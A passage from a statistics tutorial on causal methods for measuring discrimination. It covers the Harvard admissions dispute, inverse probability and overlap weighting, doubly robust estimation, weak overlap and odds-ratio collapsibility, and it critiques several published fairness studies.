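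A loss of 1.02 points is large when only about 5% of applicants get in. Arcidiacono and colleagues calculate that Asian Americans would be 19% more likely to be admitted if Harvard treated them as it treats white applicants, or 10% more likely if the model includes the personal rating. The raw gap has the opposite sign because Asian American applicants had much stronger academic records.

The court said that, as a general rule, analysts should leave out variables that race affects, because such variables absorb part of the effect being measured. But it also noted that without the rating, differences in applicants' essays and recommendation letters would go unmeasured, because that information appears nowhere else in the data.

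Adjusting for a rating can give the wrong answer, and so can leaving it out. Suppose, as an invented example, that admission depends on the sum of an applicant's rating R and the quality of their essay q, and that q is not in the data. At one university, officers take a point off the rating of every protected applicant, so R = q − A, where A is 1 for protected applicants and 0 for everyone else. The sum is then 2q − A, so being protected lowers it by one point. If both groups write equally good essays, a regression that leaves out the rating will find that penalty. A regression that includes the rating will compare applicants with equal ratings, and among these the protected applicants' essays are one point better. Since q = R + A, the sum is 2R + A, and the university will appear to favour protected applicants by one point.

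At another university the officers rate everyone fairly, so R = q, but the protected group's essays are half a point weaker on average. The sum is 2q, and membership has no effect on it. The regression that includes the rating is correct here, and leaving the rating out produces a false one-point penalty.

Whether to adjust for the personal rating therefore depends on whether Harvard's officers let race influence it, and the economists' arguments about that were more informative than the admissions models. Arcidiacono estimated that an average Asian American applicant outside the favoured categories had a 17.8% chance of a rating of 1 or 2, and would have had a 21.6% chance without any racial preference. Harvard offered no competing model of the rating, and the court accepted that the association between race and the rating was real. Arcidiacono and colleagues add that Asian Americans were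 stronger on the recorded traits that predict a good personal rating, and that a similar analysis of the University of North Carolina found no gap between Asian American and white applicants. Harvard's alumni interviewers also gave the two groups high personal ratings at similar rates.

In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card replied that unexplained gaps are best read as differences that the data measure imperfectly. The letters from schools provided some evidence for this. Among applicants with the second-best academic rating, about 43% of white applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. Card also noted that the personal rating predicts admission better than the academic rating does. This argument is weaker because a biased rating could predict the decisions of the people who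 assign it just as well as a fair one could.

Asian Americans received better academic and extracurricular ratings than their recorded traits predicted, which Arcidiacono attributed to strengths that the data did not capture. Unrecorded traits might also explain why their personal ratings were lower than predicted. Arcidiacono and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing how the racial differences changed as they added controls. The differences in most ratings shrank, as one would expect if traits missing from the simpler models had produced them, but the difference in the personal rating grew. I think this pattern makes it more likely than not that race had some influence on the personal rating, but it doesn't show how large that influence was.

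The court conceded that the disparity had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained". It thought that slight unconscious bias was possible, but that letters, high school achievements and real differences between applicants more likely accounted for most of the disparity.

The court also treated an effect of race as direct only if it arose inside Harvard's admissions process, so bias among teachers who wrote weaker letters for Asian Americans was not Harvard's responsibility. In the terms used above, the treatment is the officers' perception of race when they read the file. Parental occupation comes before that perception and should be adjusted for, as Card argued. Arcidiacono had left it out because Harvard's occupation categories seemed to change from year to year. The personal rating comes after the perception, but so do the academic and extracurricular ratings, which both economists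 included. Adjusting for those two ratings would exaggerate the penalty against Asian Americans in admission if officers had rated them too generously, as the court thought possible, and would hide part of it if officers had rated them too harshly.

The trial court considered models with and without the personal rating reasonable and ruled for Harvard. On appeal, the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended Card's use of the rating as methodologically sound. The appeals court upheld the ruling and distinguished race "being correlated with the personal rating" from race influencing it (quoted in The College Fix, *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*). In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard for openly using race in admissions, so the justices did not have to choose between the two economists' models.

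## How does inverse probability weighting estimate the effect?

Once an analyst has chosen the confounders, the adjustment formula requires an average outcome for each group at every combination of their values. When birth region is the only confounder, that means four averages. With twenty yes-or-no confounders there are more than a million combinations, and most of them will be empty. Inverse probability weighting gets around this by reducing all the confounders to one number, the propensity score:

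e(z) = P(A = 1 | Z = z).

The propensity score is the probability that someone with confounder values z belongs to the protected group. For the constructed employer's applicants, it is 400/500 = 0.8 in the North and 100/500 = 0.2 in the South. In medicine, the score describes how patients come to receive one treatment instead of another. Nobody assigns race to applicants, so in a study of discrimination the score describes only how the groups differ in their confounders.

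Each person's weight is one over the probability of being in the group they are actually in, which is 1/e(z) for protected people and 1/(1 − e(z)) for everyone else. Only one southern applicant in five is protected, so each protected southerner counts five times. According to *Pseudo-Empirical Likelihood Methods for Causal Inference* (2024), Horvitz and Thompson introduced this weighting in survey sampling in 1952 to estimate population totals from samples in which some people were more likely to appear than others. The protected applicants are a sample of this kind, because they are the only applicants whose Y(1) is recorded and they come disproportionately from the North.

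### Why the weights work

The proof that weighting recovers the average potential outcome is short:

E[AY / e(Z)] = E[A Y(1) / e(Z)]

= E[ E[A | Z] × E[Y(1) | Z] / e(Z) ]

= E[ E[Y(1) | Z] ]

= E[Y(1)].

The first line relies on consistency, since Y equals Y(1) whenever A = 1 and the term is zero otherwise. The second line takes averages within each value of Z and, because there is no unmeasured confounding, splits the average of a product into a product of averages. E[A | Z] is the propensity score, so it cancels, and overlap ensures that the score is never zero. By the same argument, the mean of (1 − A)Y / (1 − e(Z)) equals the mean of Y(0). Weighting relies on the same assumptions as the adjustment formula, so it cannot make up for a bad choice of confounders.

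The weights change the hiring records as follows:

| Birth region | Group | Applicants | Weight | Weighted applicants | Weighted hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Protected | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 150 |
| North | Others | 100 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| South | Protected | 100 | 5 | 500 | 250 |
| South | Others | 400 | 1.25 | 500 | 350 |

Each group now counts as 1,000 applicants, half of them from each region. The weighted hiring rates are 400/1,000 = 0.40 for the protected group and 550/1,000 = 0.55 for the others, so the estimated effect is −0.15.

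The adjustment formula gave the same figure. The two methods always agree when the confounder has a few distinct values and the analyst uses the observed shares; the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes the proof as an exercise. With many confounders, the analyst has to estimate the propensity score with a model, usually a logistic regression of group membership on the confounders, and the methods can then disagree.

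### Plain, normalised and stabilised weights

The plain form of the estimator divides each group's weighted total by the number of people in the data, n. With ê for the estimated score, it is

(1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ / ê(Zᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − ê(Zᵢ)).

The normalised form divides each group's weighted total by the sum of that group's weights instead. In the hiring example, both sums are 1,000, so the two forms give the same estimate.

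The plain and normalised forms give different estimates when the estimated scores are slightly off. Suppose a model puts the northern score at 0.75 instead of 0.8. The protected group's weights then add up to 1,033 and the others' to 900. The plain form gives hiring rates of 0.41 and 0.51, so membership seems to lower the chance of a job by 10 points. If the analyst studies rejections instead, the same weights give rates of 0.62 and 0.39, so membership seems to raise the chance of rejection by 23 points. The two effects should be the same size, because the employer rejects everyone he does not hire. The normalised form gives 17 points for both, which is consistent but still wrong.

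*A First Course in Causal Inference* shows how much the two forms can differ, using American survey data on school meals and children's body mass index. The plain form estimates the effect of the meals at −1.5, the normalised form at −0.16, and a regression at −0.02. The plain estimate is three times its standard error, so someone who computed only that estimate would have reported a clear effect. There is little reason to use the plain form with estimated scores.

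Stabilised weights multiply each weight by the overall share of the person's group, giving P(A = 1)/e(z) for protected people and P(A = 0)/(1 − e(z)) for the others. In the hiring example, the weights of 1.25 and 5 become 0.625 and 2.5, and each group's weights add up to its real size of 500. Software that treats weights as head counts then counts 1,000 applicants instead of 2,000. *Real world data and data science in medical research* presents stabilisation as a response to very large weights, but it helps only to a limited extent because every weight in a group shrinks by the same factor. A person who dominated the group's average still dominates it, and the normalised estimate does not change.

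### Weights for the effect on the protected group

To estimate the effect on the protected group, the analyst gives its members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight equal to the odds of membership, e(z)/(1 − e(z)). These odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for northerners and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for southerners. The 100 northerners outside the group then count as 400 and the 400 southerners as 100, which matches the protected group's mix of regions. Their weighted hires are 40 × 4 + 280 × 0.25 = 230 out of 500, a hiring rate of 0.46. The protected group's hiring rate is 0.34, so the effect is 0.34 − 0.46 = −0.12.

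A general formula links this figure to the average causal effect. If τ(z) is the average effect among people with confounder values z, then

effect on the protected group − average causal effect = cov(e(Z), τ(Z)) / P(A = 1).

In the hiring example, the covariance is 0.015. It is positive because the effect is less negative in the North, where the propensity score is high. Dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.03, which is the difference between the two effects (−0.12 and −0.15). The two effects are equal whenever the effect's size is unrelated to the propensity score.

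Questions about racial disparity usually concern the effect on the protected group, as Ridgeway (2025), in *L9 Boosted propensity score estimation*, points out, because they ask what would have happened to minority defendants if courts had handled their cases like those of white defendants. He applies the odds weights to 326 Florida murder cases from 1976 and 1977:

| Defendant | Victim | Cases | Death sentences | Weight |
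|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 103 | 6 | 1 |
| Black | White | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| White | Black | 9 | 0 | 11.4 |
| White | White | 151 | 19 | 0.42 |

Courts sentenced 10.2% of the black defendants to death and 11.9% of the white ones. After weighting, 62% of victims are black in both groups, and the rate for white defendants falls to 4.8%. The estimated effect of being black is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 10.9. An ordinary regression that includes the victim's race gives 5.0 points, because it gives more weight to cases with white victims, where the two groups of defendants are more evenly mixed.

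The 5.5-point effect depends heavily on the nine cases in which a white defendant had a black victim. If one of those defendants had been sentenced to death, the weighted rate for white defendants would have been 11.7% and the effect would have changed sign. Ridgeway also warns that unrecorded facts, such as the relationship between killer and victim, could reverse the result again. The victim's race is a confounder only if the cause is the court's perception of the defendant's race, rather than the defendant's race from birth.

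Weights can isolate a direct effect too. Plečko and Bareinboim use a formula that weights the protected group so that its mediators match those of everyone else. At the firm where women had better appraisals but got less credit for them, 80% of women and 40% of men had strong appraisals. A woman with a strong appraisal gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a woman with a weak one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The women's weighted promotion rate is

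0.8 × 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.28.

This is the 28% found before for women's promotion rates combined with men's appraisals.

### Stratification and matching

Rosenbaum and Rubin, who introduced the propensity score in 1983, proved that if adjusting for a set of confounders is enough, adjusting for the score alone is too. For example, a 50-year-old northerner and a 30-year-old southerner might both have a score of 0.3. Among people with that score, the protected group and the others have the same mix of ages and regions. An analyst can therefore compare the two groups among people with the same score, without using weights.

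Stratification sorts people by estimated propensity score into a few strata, usually five, and averages the gaps in outcome within them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reproduces Rosenbaum and Rubin's comparison of heart surgery with drug treatment, which reduced 74 patient characteristics to five strata of 303 patients each. Surgery patients improved more often in every stratum, by 19 to 41 percentage points, with an average of 31. Stratification is also fairly robust to a poor propensity model, because only the order of the scores matters.

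Five strata remove about 90% of the bias that the recorded confounders cause, according to *Causal inference with large-scale assessments in education from a Bayesian perspective*. Some bias remains because scores still vary within each stratum. Narrower strata would reduce it, but Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, note that a narrow stratum may contain only one of the two groups. This is likely when the protected group is a small minority or when the confounders predict group membership well, and both are common in data on discrimination.

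Matching pairs each protected person with someone outside the group who has a similar score, then averages the differences in outcome within pairs. Analysts often reject pairs whose scores are too far apart. *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection* gives the usual limit as 0.2 standard deviations of the score. In the hiring example, there are 400 protected northerners but only 100 other northerners to pair them with. If the analyst can reuse people, each of the 100 appears in about four pairs, while only a quarter of the 400 southerners outside the group appear in any. These rates match the odds weights of 4 and 0.25, so matching gives the same effect of −0.12.

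If the analyst cannot reuse people, 300 protected northerners have no partner and drop out. The 200 protected people who remain are half northern and half southern, and the average effect on them is −0.15. That estimate is correct for those 200 but does not describe the whole protected group.

### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting requires a correct model of group membership. One can instead model the outcome, predict what everyone's outcome would be inside and outside the protected group, and average the difference. The doubly robust estimator combines the two models. Let g₁(z) and g₀(z) be the outcome model's predictions for people with confounder values z inside and outside the protected group. The estimates are

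E[Y(1)] ≈ average of g₁(Z) + A(Y − g₁(Z)) / ê(Z)

E[Y(0)] ≈ average of g₀(Z) + (1 − A)(Y − g₀(Z)) / (1 − ê(Z)),

where both averages cover everyone. The first term in each line is the prediction. The second takes the prediction errors for people whose outcome is on record and weights them to estimate how far off the predictions are on average.

Suppose first that an analyst of the hiring records wrongly gives every applicant a score of 0.5. Weighting alone would then return the raw gap of −0.30. But suppose the outcome model is correct and predicts hiring rates of 0.30 and 0.50 for protected northerners and southerners, and 0.40 and 0.70 for the others. The prediction errors average zero within each region and group, so the second terms vanish whatever the weights are. What is left is

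(0.30 + 0.50)/2 − (0.40 + 0.70)/2 = 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15.

Now suppose the scores are correct but the outcome model ignores region and predicts the raw rates, 0.34 for every applicant as a protected person and 0.64 for every applicant as one of the others. The outcome model alone would return −0.30. Its predictions are too high for northerners and too low for southerners:

| Region and group | Actual rate minus prediction | Weighted applicants | Contribution |
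|---|---|---|---|
| North, protected | −0.04 | 500 | −20 |
| South, protected | +0.16 | 500 | +80 |
| North, others | −0.24 | 500 | −120 |
| South, others | +0.06 | 500 | +30 |

Dividing by 1,000 applicants gives corrections of +0.06 and −0.09. The corrected estimates are 0.34 + 0.06 = 0.40 and 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, so the effect is again −0.15. If both models were wrong in these ways, the corrections would be zero and the estimated effect would be −0.30.

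The general reason is that the error in the estimate of E[Y(1)] is a product:

E[ (e(Z) − ê(Z)) / ê(Z) × (E[Y(1) | Z] − g₁(Z)) ].

The first factor is zero if the propensity model is right and the second if the outcome model is. When both are wrong, the two errors multiply, and the result can be worse than either method alone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates this with 500 data sets of 500 people each. The average errors were:

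| Models | Outcome model alone | Normalised weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Propensity wrong | 0.00 | −0.75 | −0.01 |
| Outcome wrong | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Both wrong | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

The doubly robust estimates also varied about half as much between data sets as the weighted ones when both models were right, but twice as much when both were wrong. Real models are rarely exactly right, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds.

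One response is to replace both models with flexible machine learning models, an approach called double machine learning. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend it for fairness analysis, together with sample splitting, which means fitting the models on one part of the data and computing the effect on another. Without splitting, a flexible model can fit the noise in a person's own outcome, which makes its prediction errors look smaller than they are.

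### Standard errors

The analyst estimates the weights from the same records used to estimate the effect, and the standard error should account for this. A common shortcut is the robust or "sandwich" formula in statistical software, which treats the weights as known. For the average causal effect, the resulting standard error is, if anything, too large. In the hiring example it is 0.040, while a formula that accounts for estimating the weights gives 0.039 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to −0.07.

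Allowing for the uncertainty in the estimated scores makes the standard error smaller because estimated scores also even out chance differences between the groups, which the true scores would leave in place. Williamson, Forbes and White (2013), in *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting*, show that in large samples weighting by estimated scores makes the results of a randomised trial more precise, even though the experimenter knows the true scores.

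The shortcut of treating the weights as known is less safe for the effect on the protected group. Reifeis and Hudgens (2020), in *On variance of the treatment effect in the treated*, prove that the resulting variance estimate can be too large or too small. Orihara (2023), in *Evaluating the Conservativeness of Robust Sandwich Variance Estimator*, finds that it often makes confidence intervals too narrow. Ridgeway's interval for the Florida cases comes from software that takes this shortcut. A better formula would not help much there, because none of the nine most heavily weighted defendants received a death sentence, and without variation in their outcomes there is little basis for estimating the uncertainty of that zero rate.

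Reifeis and Hudgens recommend solving the equations for the propensity model and the effect together, which yields a standard error that accounts for both. The bootstrap is easier to program:

1. Draw 1,000 records at random from the 1,000 applicants, allowing repeats.
2. Estimate the propensity scores again from the new sample and recompute the effect.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the standard deviation of the results.

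The bootstrap works for weighted and doubly robust estimates, but Abadie and Imbens showed in 2008 that this simple version fails for matching.

### Checking balance before looking at outcomes

Correct weights give the confounders similar distributions in both groups, and an analyst can check this without the outcomes. Donald Rubin argued that analysts should settle the propensity model before seeing the outcomes, since someone who can see the estimated effect may keep changing the model until the effect looks right.

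The basic check compares the weighted average of each confounder between the groups. In the hiring example, 80% of the protected group and 20% of the others come from the North before weighting, and 50% of each group does after weighting. Another way to check is to treat each confounder as the outcome and estimate the effect of group membership on it. The estimate should be close to zero, because group membership does not affect confounders.

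Checking one variable at a time can miss differences in combinations of variables. Ridgeway used a national survey to compare people who had used heroin with people who had not. He estimated the scores by logistic regression on race, sex, age and marital status. After weighting, the groups matched closely on each of the four variables, but white men made up 51% of the comparison group and 46% of the heroin users. When he estimated the scores with boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, that difference fell below 3 percentage points.

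How well a propensity model predicts group membership is a poor guide to its quality, although Ogura and Takeda suggest judging it this way. A model could predict membership perfectly only if the groups did not overlap at all. Some newer methods aim to balance the confounders directly. Energy balancing, one of the methods that *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* compares, uses no propensity model and instead finds the weights that bring the confounders closest to their distribution in the target population.

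Good balance doesn't show that the analyst chose the right variables. Weighting would balance region just as well if landlords controlled it, which would make it a mediator. Researchers also don't always report the checks. *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* found that, among 894 medical studies, 26% of those that used weighting and 13% of those that used matching did not say whether they had assessed their propensity scores.

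Before looking at outcomes, an analyst can also calculate how much information remains after weighting. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. With the odds weights, the 500 applicants outside the protected group have an effective sample size of 500² / 1,625, or about 154.

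## When do weighted estimates go wrong?

No weight in the constructed hiring example is larger than 5, because neither region is more than 80% one group. Real data often has more uneven splits. If a person's propensity score is 0.01, only one in a hundred people with the same confounder values belongs to the protected group, and inverse probability weighting counts that one person a hundred times.

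### Weak overlap

In this invented example, an employer gets 1,000 applicants from each of two towns, and town is the only confounder. Half of the applicants from the mixed town are in the protected group, but only 1% of those from the segregated town are.

| Town | Protected applicants | Other applicants | Weight of each protected applicant | Effect of membership on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
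| Mixed | 500 | 500 | 2 | −4 points |
| Segregated | 10 | 990 | 100 | −20 points |

After weighting, the ten protected applicants from the segregated town count for as much as the 500 from the mixed town. If the employer had hired one more of the ten, the estimated hiring rate for the protected group would be 5 points higher. The protected group's effective sample size is 2,000² / 102,000, or about 39, although 510 protected people applied.

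When overlap is weak, the usual confidence interval, which is based on the standard error, can be unreliable. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a normal distribution, but *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) cites a proof by Ma and Wang that weighted estimates may not do so in this case.

*A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of weak overlap. One group may be missing from part of the data by chance, in which case a larger sample would help. Or the groups may differ structurally, so that certain people could never appear in one of them, in which case no amount of data would be enough to estimate the average effect over everyone.

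Analysts add confounders to make the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more believable, but each one also makes the groups easier to tell apart. Clivio (2025), in *Towards Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation with High-Dimensional Covariates*, describes a result by D'Amour and colleagues. For propensity scores to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1 as the number of covariates grows, each covariate must differ very little between the groups, which is a strong requirement for data on race or sex.

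The doubly robust estimator has the same problem because it also divides by the propensity score. According to *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), weak overlap raises the lowest variance achievable by this estimator and its close relatives, including double machine learning.

### Trimming, capping and overlap weights

Trimming means dropping people with extreme propensity scores. A popular rule of thumb, which *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) traces to Crump and colleagues, keeps only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the example of the two towns, this rule drops everyone in the segregated one.

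Capping, or truncation, keeps everyone but limits the weights. If the analyst treats every score below 0.1 as 0.1, each protected applicant from the segregated town counts ten times instead of a hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that capping is still meant to estimate the effect on the whole population but can bias the estimate. With this cap, the segregated town would make up 9% of the weighted protected group and 52% of the weighted others, so town would again confound the comparison.

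Overlap weights, which *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2016) introduced under that name, weight each person by the probability of being in the opposite group. A protected person gets 1 − e(z) and anyone else gets e(z). In the segregated town, each protected applicant gets 0.99 and each of the others gets 0.01, so both groups count as 9.9 people. In the mixed town, both count as 250. No weight can exceed 1, and evenly mixed towns count most for their size. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* that the weights balance the average of every confounder exactly if the scores come from a logistic regression, and that in large samples they give the smallest variance of any weights in their class.

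The price is that the estimate describes different people:

| Method | Share of the segregated town | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weights | 50% | −12.0 points |
| Trimming to scores of 0.1 to 0.9 | 0% | −4.0 points |
| Overlap weights | 3.8% | −4.6 points |
| Odds weights, for the effect on the protected group | 2.0% | −4.3 points |

Trimming and overlap weights give little or no weight to the segregated town, where the employer discriminates most. Few protected people apply from there, so the effect on the protected group is only −4.3 points. Estimating this effect needs no large weights in this case. An applicant from that town who is outside the group, for example, has an odds weight of only about 0.01. The effect is hard to estimate only where propensity scores are near 1, because protected people there have almost no counterparts outside the group. Even then,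 *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) finds that weights chosen to balance the confounders directly can often still estimate it.

Analysts can also use overlap weights without realising it. In the Florida murder cases, the regression that included the victim's race gave an effect of 5.0 percentage points, which is exactly the overlap-weighted estimate. Cases with black victims get 16% of the weight in that estimate, compared with 62% when the target is black defendants. If a court had sentenced one of the nine white defendants with black victims to death, the regression estimate would have dropped to 3.3 points, while the estimate for black defendants would have changed sign.

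In *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, Li and Li (2022) compare health spending by 9,830 white and 1,446 Asian adults in a 2009 American survey. Following Holland, they treat the comparison as descriptive, but a descriptive comparison also needs overlap. They adjusted for health, age, sex and marital status. Given these variables, many people, especially Asians, had an estimated probability of being white close to 1.

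| Method | Extra spending by white adults | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | $2,764 | $225 |
| Inverse probability weights | $2,167 | $1,046 |
| Weights matching Asians to the white group | $2,310 | $1,054 |
| Overlap weights | $1,227 | $220 |

The first two sets of weights also left large differences in health between the groups, so Li and Li think those estimates are probably biased. They then repeated the analysis, adjusting for health but leaving differences in income, education and insurance as they were. The inverse-weighted estimate changed to −$933, with a standard error of $1,963, while the overlap-weighted estimate only moved to $1,063. The overlap estimates are more stable, but they describe people whose health and family situation would be common in either group.

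In some data sets, trimming leaves very few people. *Three Routes to One Answer* applies several trimming rules to a well-known comparison between participants in a job-training programme and people from a national survey, and the rules keep only 11% to 16% of the sample.

Pay data have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, used records of 1.7 million Swiss employees. In the private sector, 85% of men but 41% of women worked full time, and 23% of women but 3% of men worked in occupations that were more than three-quarters female. For 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector, no men were comparable on every recorded characteristic. Requiring comparable men reduced the unexplained pay gap by 6% to 50%, depending on the estimator and the sample.

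The gap can shrink after trimming even if the original gap was not exaggerated. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) points out that the analyst is no longer trying to explain the gap for the people who were dropped. For example, employers might underpay women most in jobs that almost no men do, and a comparison restricted to women with male counterparts would miss this.

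Lu and colleagues recommend overlap weights as at least a second analysis, and suggest treating a large difference from the inverse-weighted result as a warning. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) objects that weak overlap alone is not a reason to give up on estimating the effect in the whole population. This objection is especially strong in discrimination cases, where a court or regulator has usually decided whose treatment is at issue. The overlap population also differs between employers, so two employers that behave identically within each town could get different overlap-weighted estimates.

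### When covariates almost reveal the group

A wrong propensity model does the most damage when scores are near 0 or 1. Estimating a score of 0.01 as 0.02 cuts the weight from 100 to 50, while estimating 0.50 as 0.51 only lowers it from 2 to 1.96. This is one reason why, in simulations by Zhou and colleagues cited by Lu and colleagues, overlap weights gave less biased results than inverse probability weights when the model was wrong and overlap was weak.

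Ogura and Takeda compared several estimators on simulated data while developing a method for training fair models. Each data set had 2,000 people and a known effect, and they considered three difficult cases. In the first, 80% of people belonged to one group. In the second, there were only seven variables, two of them confounders. In the third, four confounders almost revealed which group a person belonged to. The squared errors were:

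| Estimator | Unequal groups | Few variables | Group almost revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 48.6 | 9.4 | 110.5 |
| Stratification | 10.3 | 0.8 | 14.9 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 6.8 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Doubly robust | 6.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Ogura and Takeda attribute the 21.4 to a wrong propensity model. That seems unlikely, because they drew each confounder from a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups but different averages. The log odds of group membership are then a linear function of the confounders, as logistic regression assumes.

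Weak overlap is a better explanation. The groups' averages were 1.5 standard deviations apart on each of the four confounders, which puts the groups 1.5 × √4 = 3 standard deviations apart overall. A typical protected person has a propensity score of about 0.99. Of the 1,000 people outside the protected group, only one or two would have a score that high, and they would have to represent half of the protected group.

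The doubly robust estimator could avoid this because the simulated outcome was a linear function of the confounders and group membership. An outcome model fitted where people are plentiful would therefore also be right where they are scarce. In real data, an analyst cannot check the model's predictions where one of the groups is missing.

The figures for stratification are not comparable with the others because Ogura and Takeda averaged the squared errors of the separate strata. If one stratum was 3 too high and another was 3 too low, they would score 9, even though their average would be right. The squared error of the overall stratified estimate can be smaller than the reported figure but not larger. Weighting therefore did worse than stratification in the third case, but its apparent advantage in the first two may come from the scoring.

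### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Researchers often report odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes because logistic regression produces them. An odds ratio is one group's odds, p/(1 − p), divided by another's.

Suppose half the applicants in each group have a degree, so that having a degree is unrelated to group membership. An employer hires as follows:

| Applicants | Others hired | Protected hired | Difference | Odds ratio |
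|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 4 |
| Without a degree | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 4 |
| All | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 3.4 |

The odds ratio is 4 among applicants with degrees and 4 among those without, but about 3.4 among all applicants, even though there is no confounding or sampling error. Odds are a curved function of probability, so averaging the probabilities before calculating the odds ratio gives a different answer from averaging the subgroup odds ratios. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, while the difference in probabilities is collapsible. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) show in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* that no general system of weights would make the overall odds ratio an average of the subgroup odds ratios.

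*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) illustrates that the discrepancy grows as the subgroups' chances move further apart. If hiring rates were about 94% and 80% with a degree, and 20% and 6% without, the odds ratio would still be 4 in each subgroup but only about 1.8 overall.

Two studies of the same employer can report different odds ratios simply because one adjusted for more variables. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that students often learn to detect confounding by checking whether an estimate changes when they adjust for a variable. But an odds ratio can change after adjustment even when there is no confounding. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by first calculating each group's weighted rate, then forming the odds ratio from those rates. The result describes the whole weighted population, and the same two rates give the difference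 in percentage points.

### Income and police stops

Khademi and colleagues estimated their two fairness measures, FACE and FACT, on two real data sets. One was the Adult census data, where the outcome was earning more than $50,000 a year. The other contained 7,593 stops by New York police in 2014, where the outcome was an arrest and the comparison was between men whom the police recorded as Black-Hispanic and white men. They used weighting for FACE and four kinds of matching for FACT. These are the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

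| Method | Women compared with men, high income | Black-Hispanic men compared with white men, arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.70) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.68) |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.53 (0.41 to 0.68) | 1.05 (0.73 to 1.51) |
| Nearest neighbour, distant pairs excluded | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.65) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.75) |
| Matching on all variables, distant pairs excluded | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.72) | 1.38 (0.97 to 1.98) |
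| Full matching | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.71) | 1.17 (0.84 to 1.63) |

FACE and FACT are differences in average outcome, so an odds ratio does not measure their size. Khademi and colleagues also included all the covariates in the final logistic regression. Their odds ratio of 0.34 therefore compares women with men who have the same recorded characteristics, and the odds ratio for the whole population could differ even if every assumption held. For a man with a 30% chance of a high income, an odds ratio of 0.34 implies a 13% chance for a comparable woman, and 0.56 implies 19%.

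The weighted income estimate uses 46,033 people, but its standard error is about as large as that of an unweighted comparison of 300. A few people with very large weights would explain this. Before matching, men's and women's average propensity scores (on the log-odds scale) were 3.35 standard deviations apart, further than in Ogura and Takeda's hardest case.

The reason may be the relationship variable, whose "husband" and "wife" categories almost always reveal a person's sex. Khademi and colleagues do not list their covariates, but their counts suggest that they used it. They report 46,033 people, the number left after removing only the records with no occupation. This implies that they had already dropped native country, which is missing from other records. They also report 45 columns, which matches the remaining variables, including six columns for relationship, if education is recorded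 as a number.

If that is right, overlap fails structurally, because most of the men in the data are husbands and almost no women could serve as their counterparts. Full matching used 28,650 people and left out the other 17,383, who were probably mostly husbands. Its odds ratio of 0.56 would then describe people whose sex can't be inferred from their family role, while the 0.34 is meant to describe everyone. All five methods still suggest that women had lower odds of a high income than men with similar records. But occupation, hours and marital status are mediators, and Khademi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates probably represent direct effects.

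On the police data, the weighted estimate was statistically significant and the matching estimates were not, but the intervals give little reason to think the estimates disagree. All five intervals overlap heavily, and one of the matching estimates, 1.38, is larger than the weighted 1.31. The matching estimates are less precise, so they can easily miss significance even when the effect is the same size. Khademi and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because FACE and FACT average over different people. None of the five estimates accounts for how officers chose whom to stop.

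Khademi and colleagues also tested their methods on synthetic data in which the protected attribute had no effect, and the estimates were close to zero. But this test could hardly have failed, because they calculated the outcome as a weighted sum of five covariates, with no random noise, and then included those covariates in the regression. The covariates fit the outcome perfectly, so the regression gives the attribute a coefficient of zero whatever weights the analyst uses. The reported estimates, such as −1.13 × 10⁻¹⁶, are rounding errors. Two of the matching methods nevertheless gave p-values below 0.05, because the standard errors were rounding errors too.

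### Eight estimators for Basque nursing homes

In *A study on group fairness in healthcare outcomes for nursing home residents*, Inouzhe, Barrio and colleagues (2023) asked whether living in a nursing home affected the care of people over 60 in the Basque Country who tested positive for COVID-19. They ran eight estimators on the same records and considered the evidence of unfairness robust if a clear majority of the confidence intervals excluded zero.

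The estimated effects on the chance of going to hospital, in percentage points, were:

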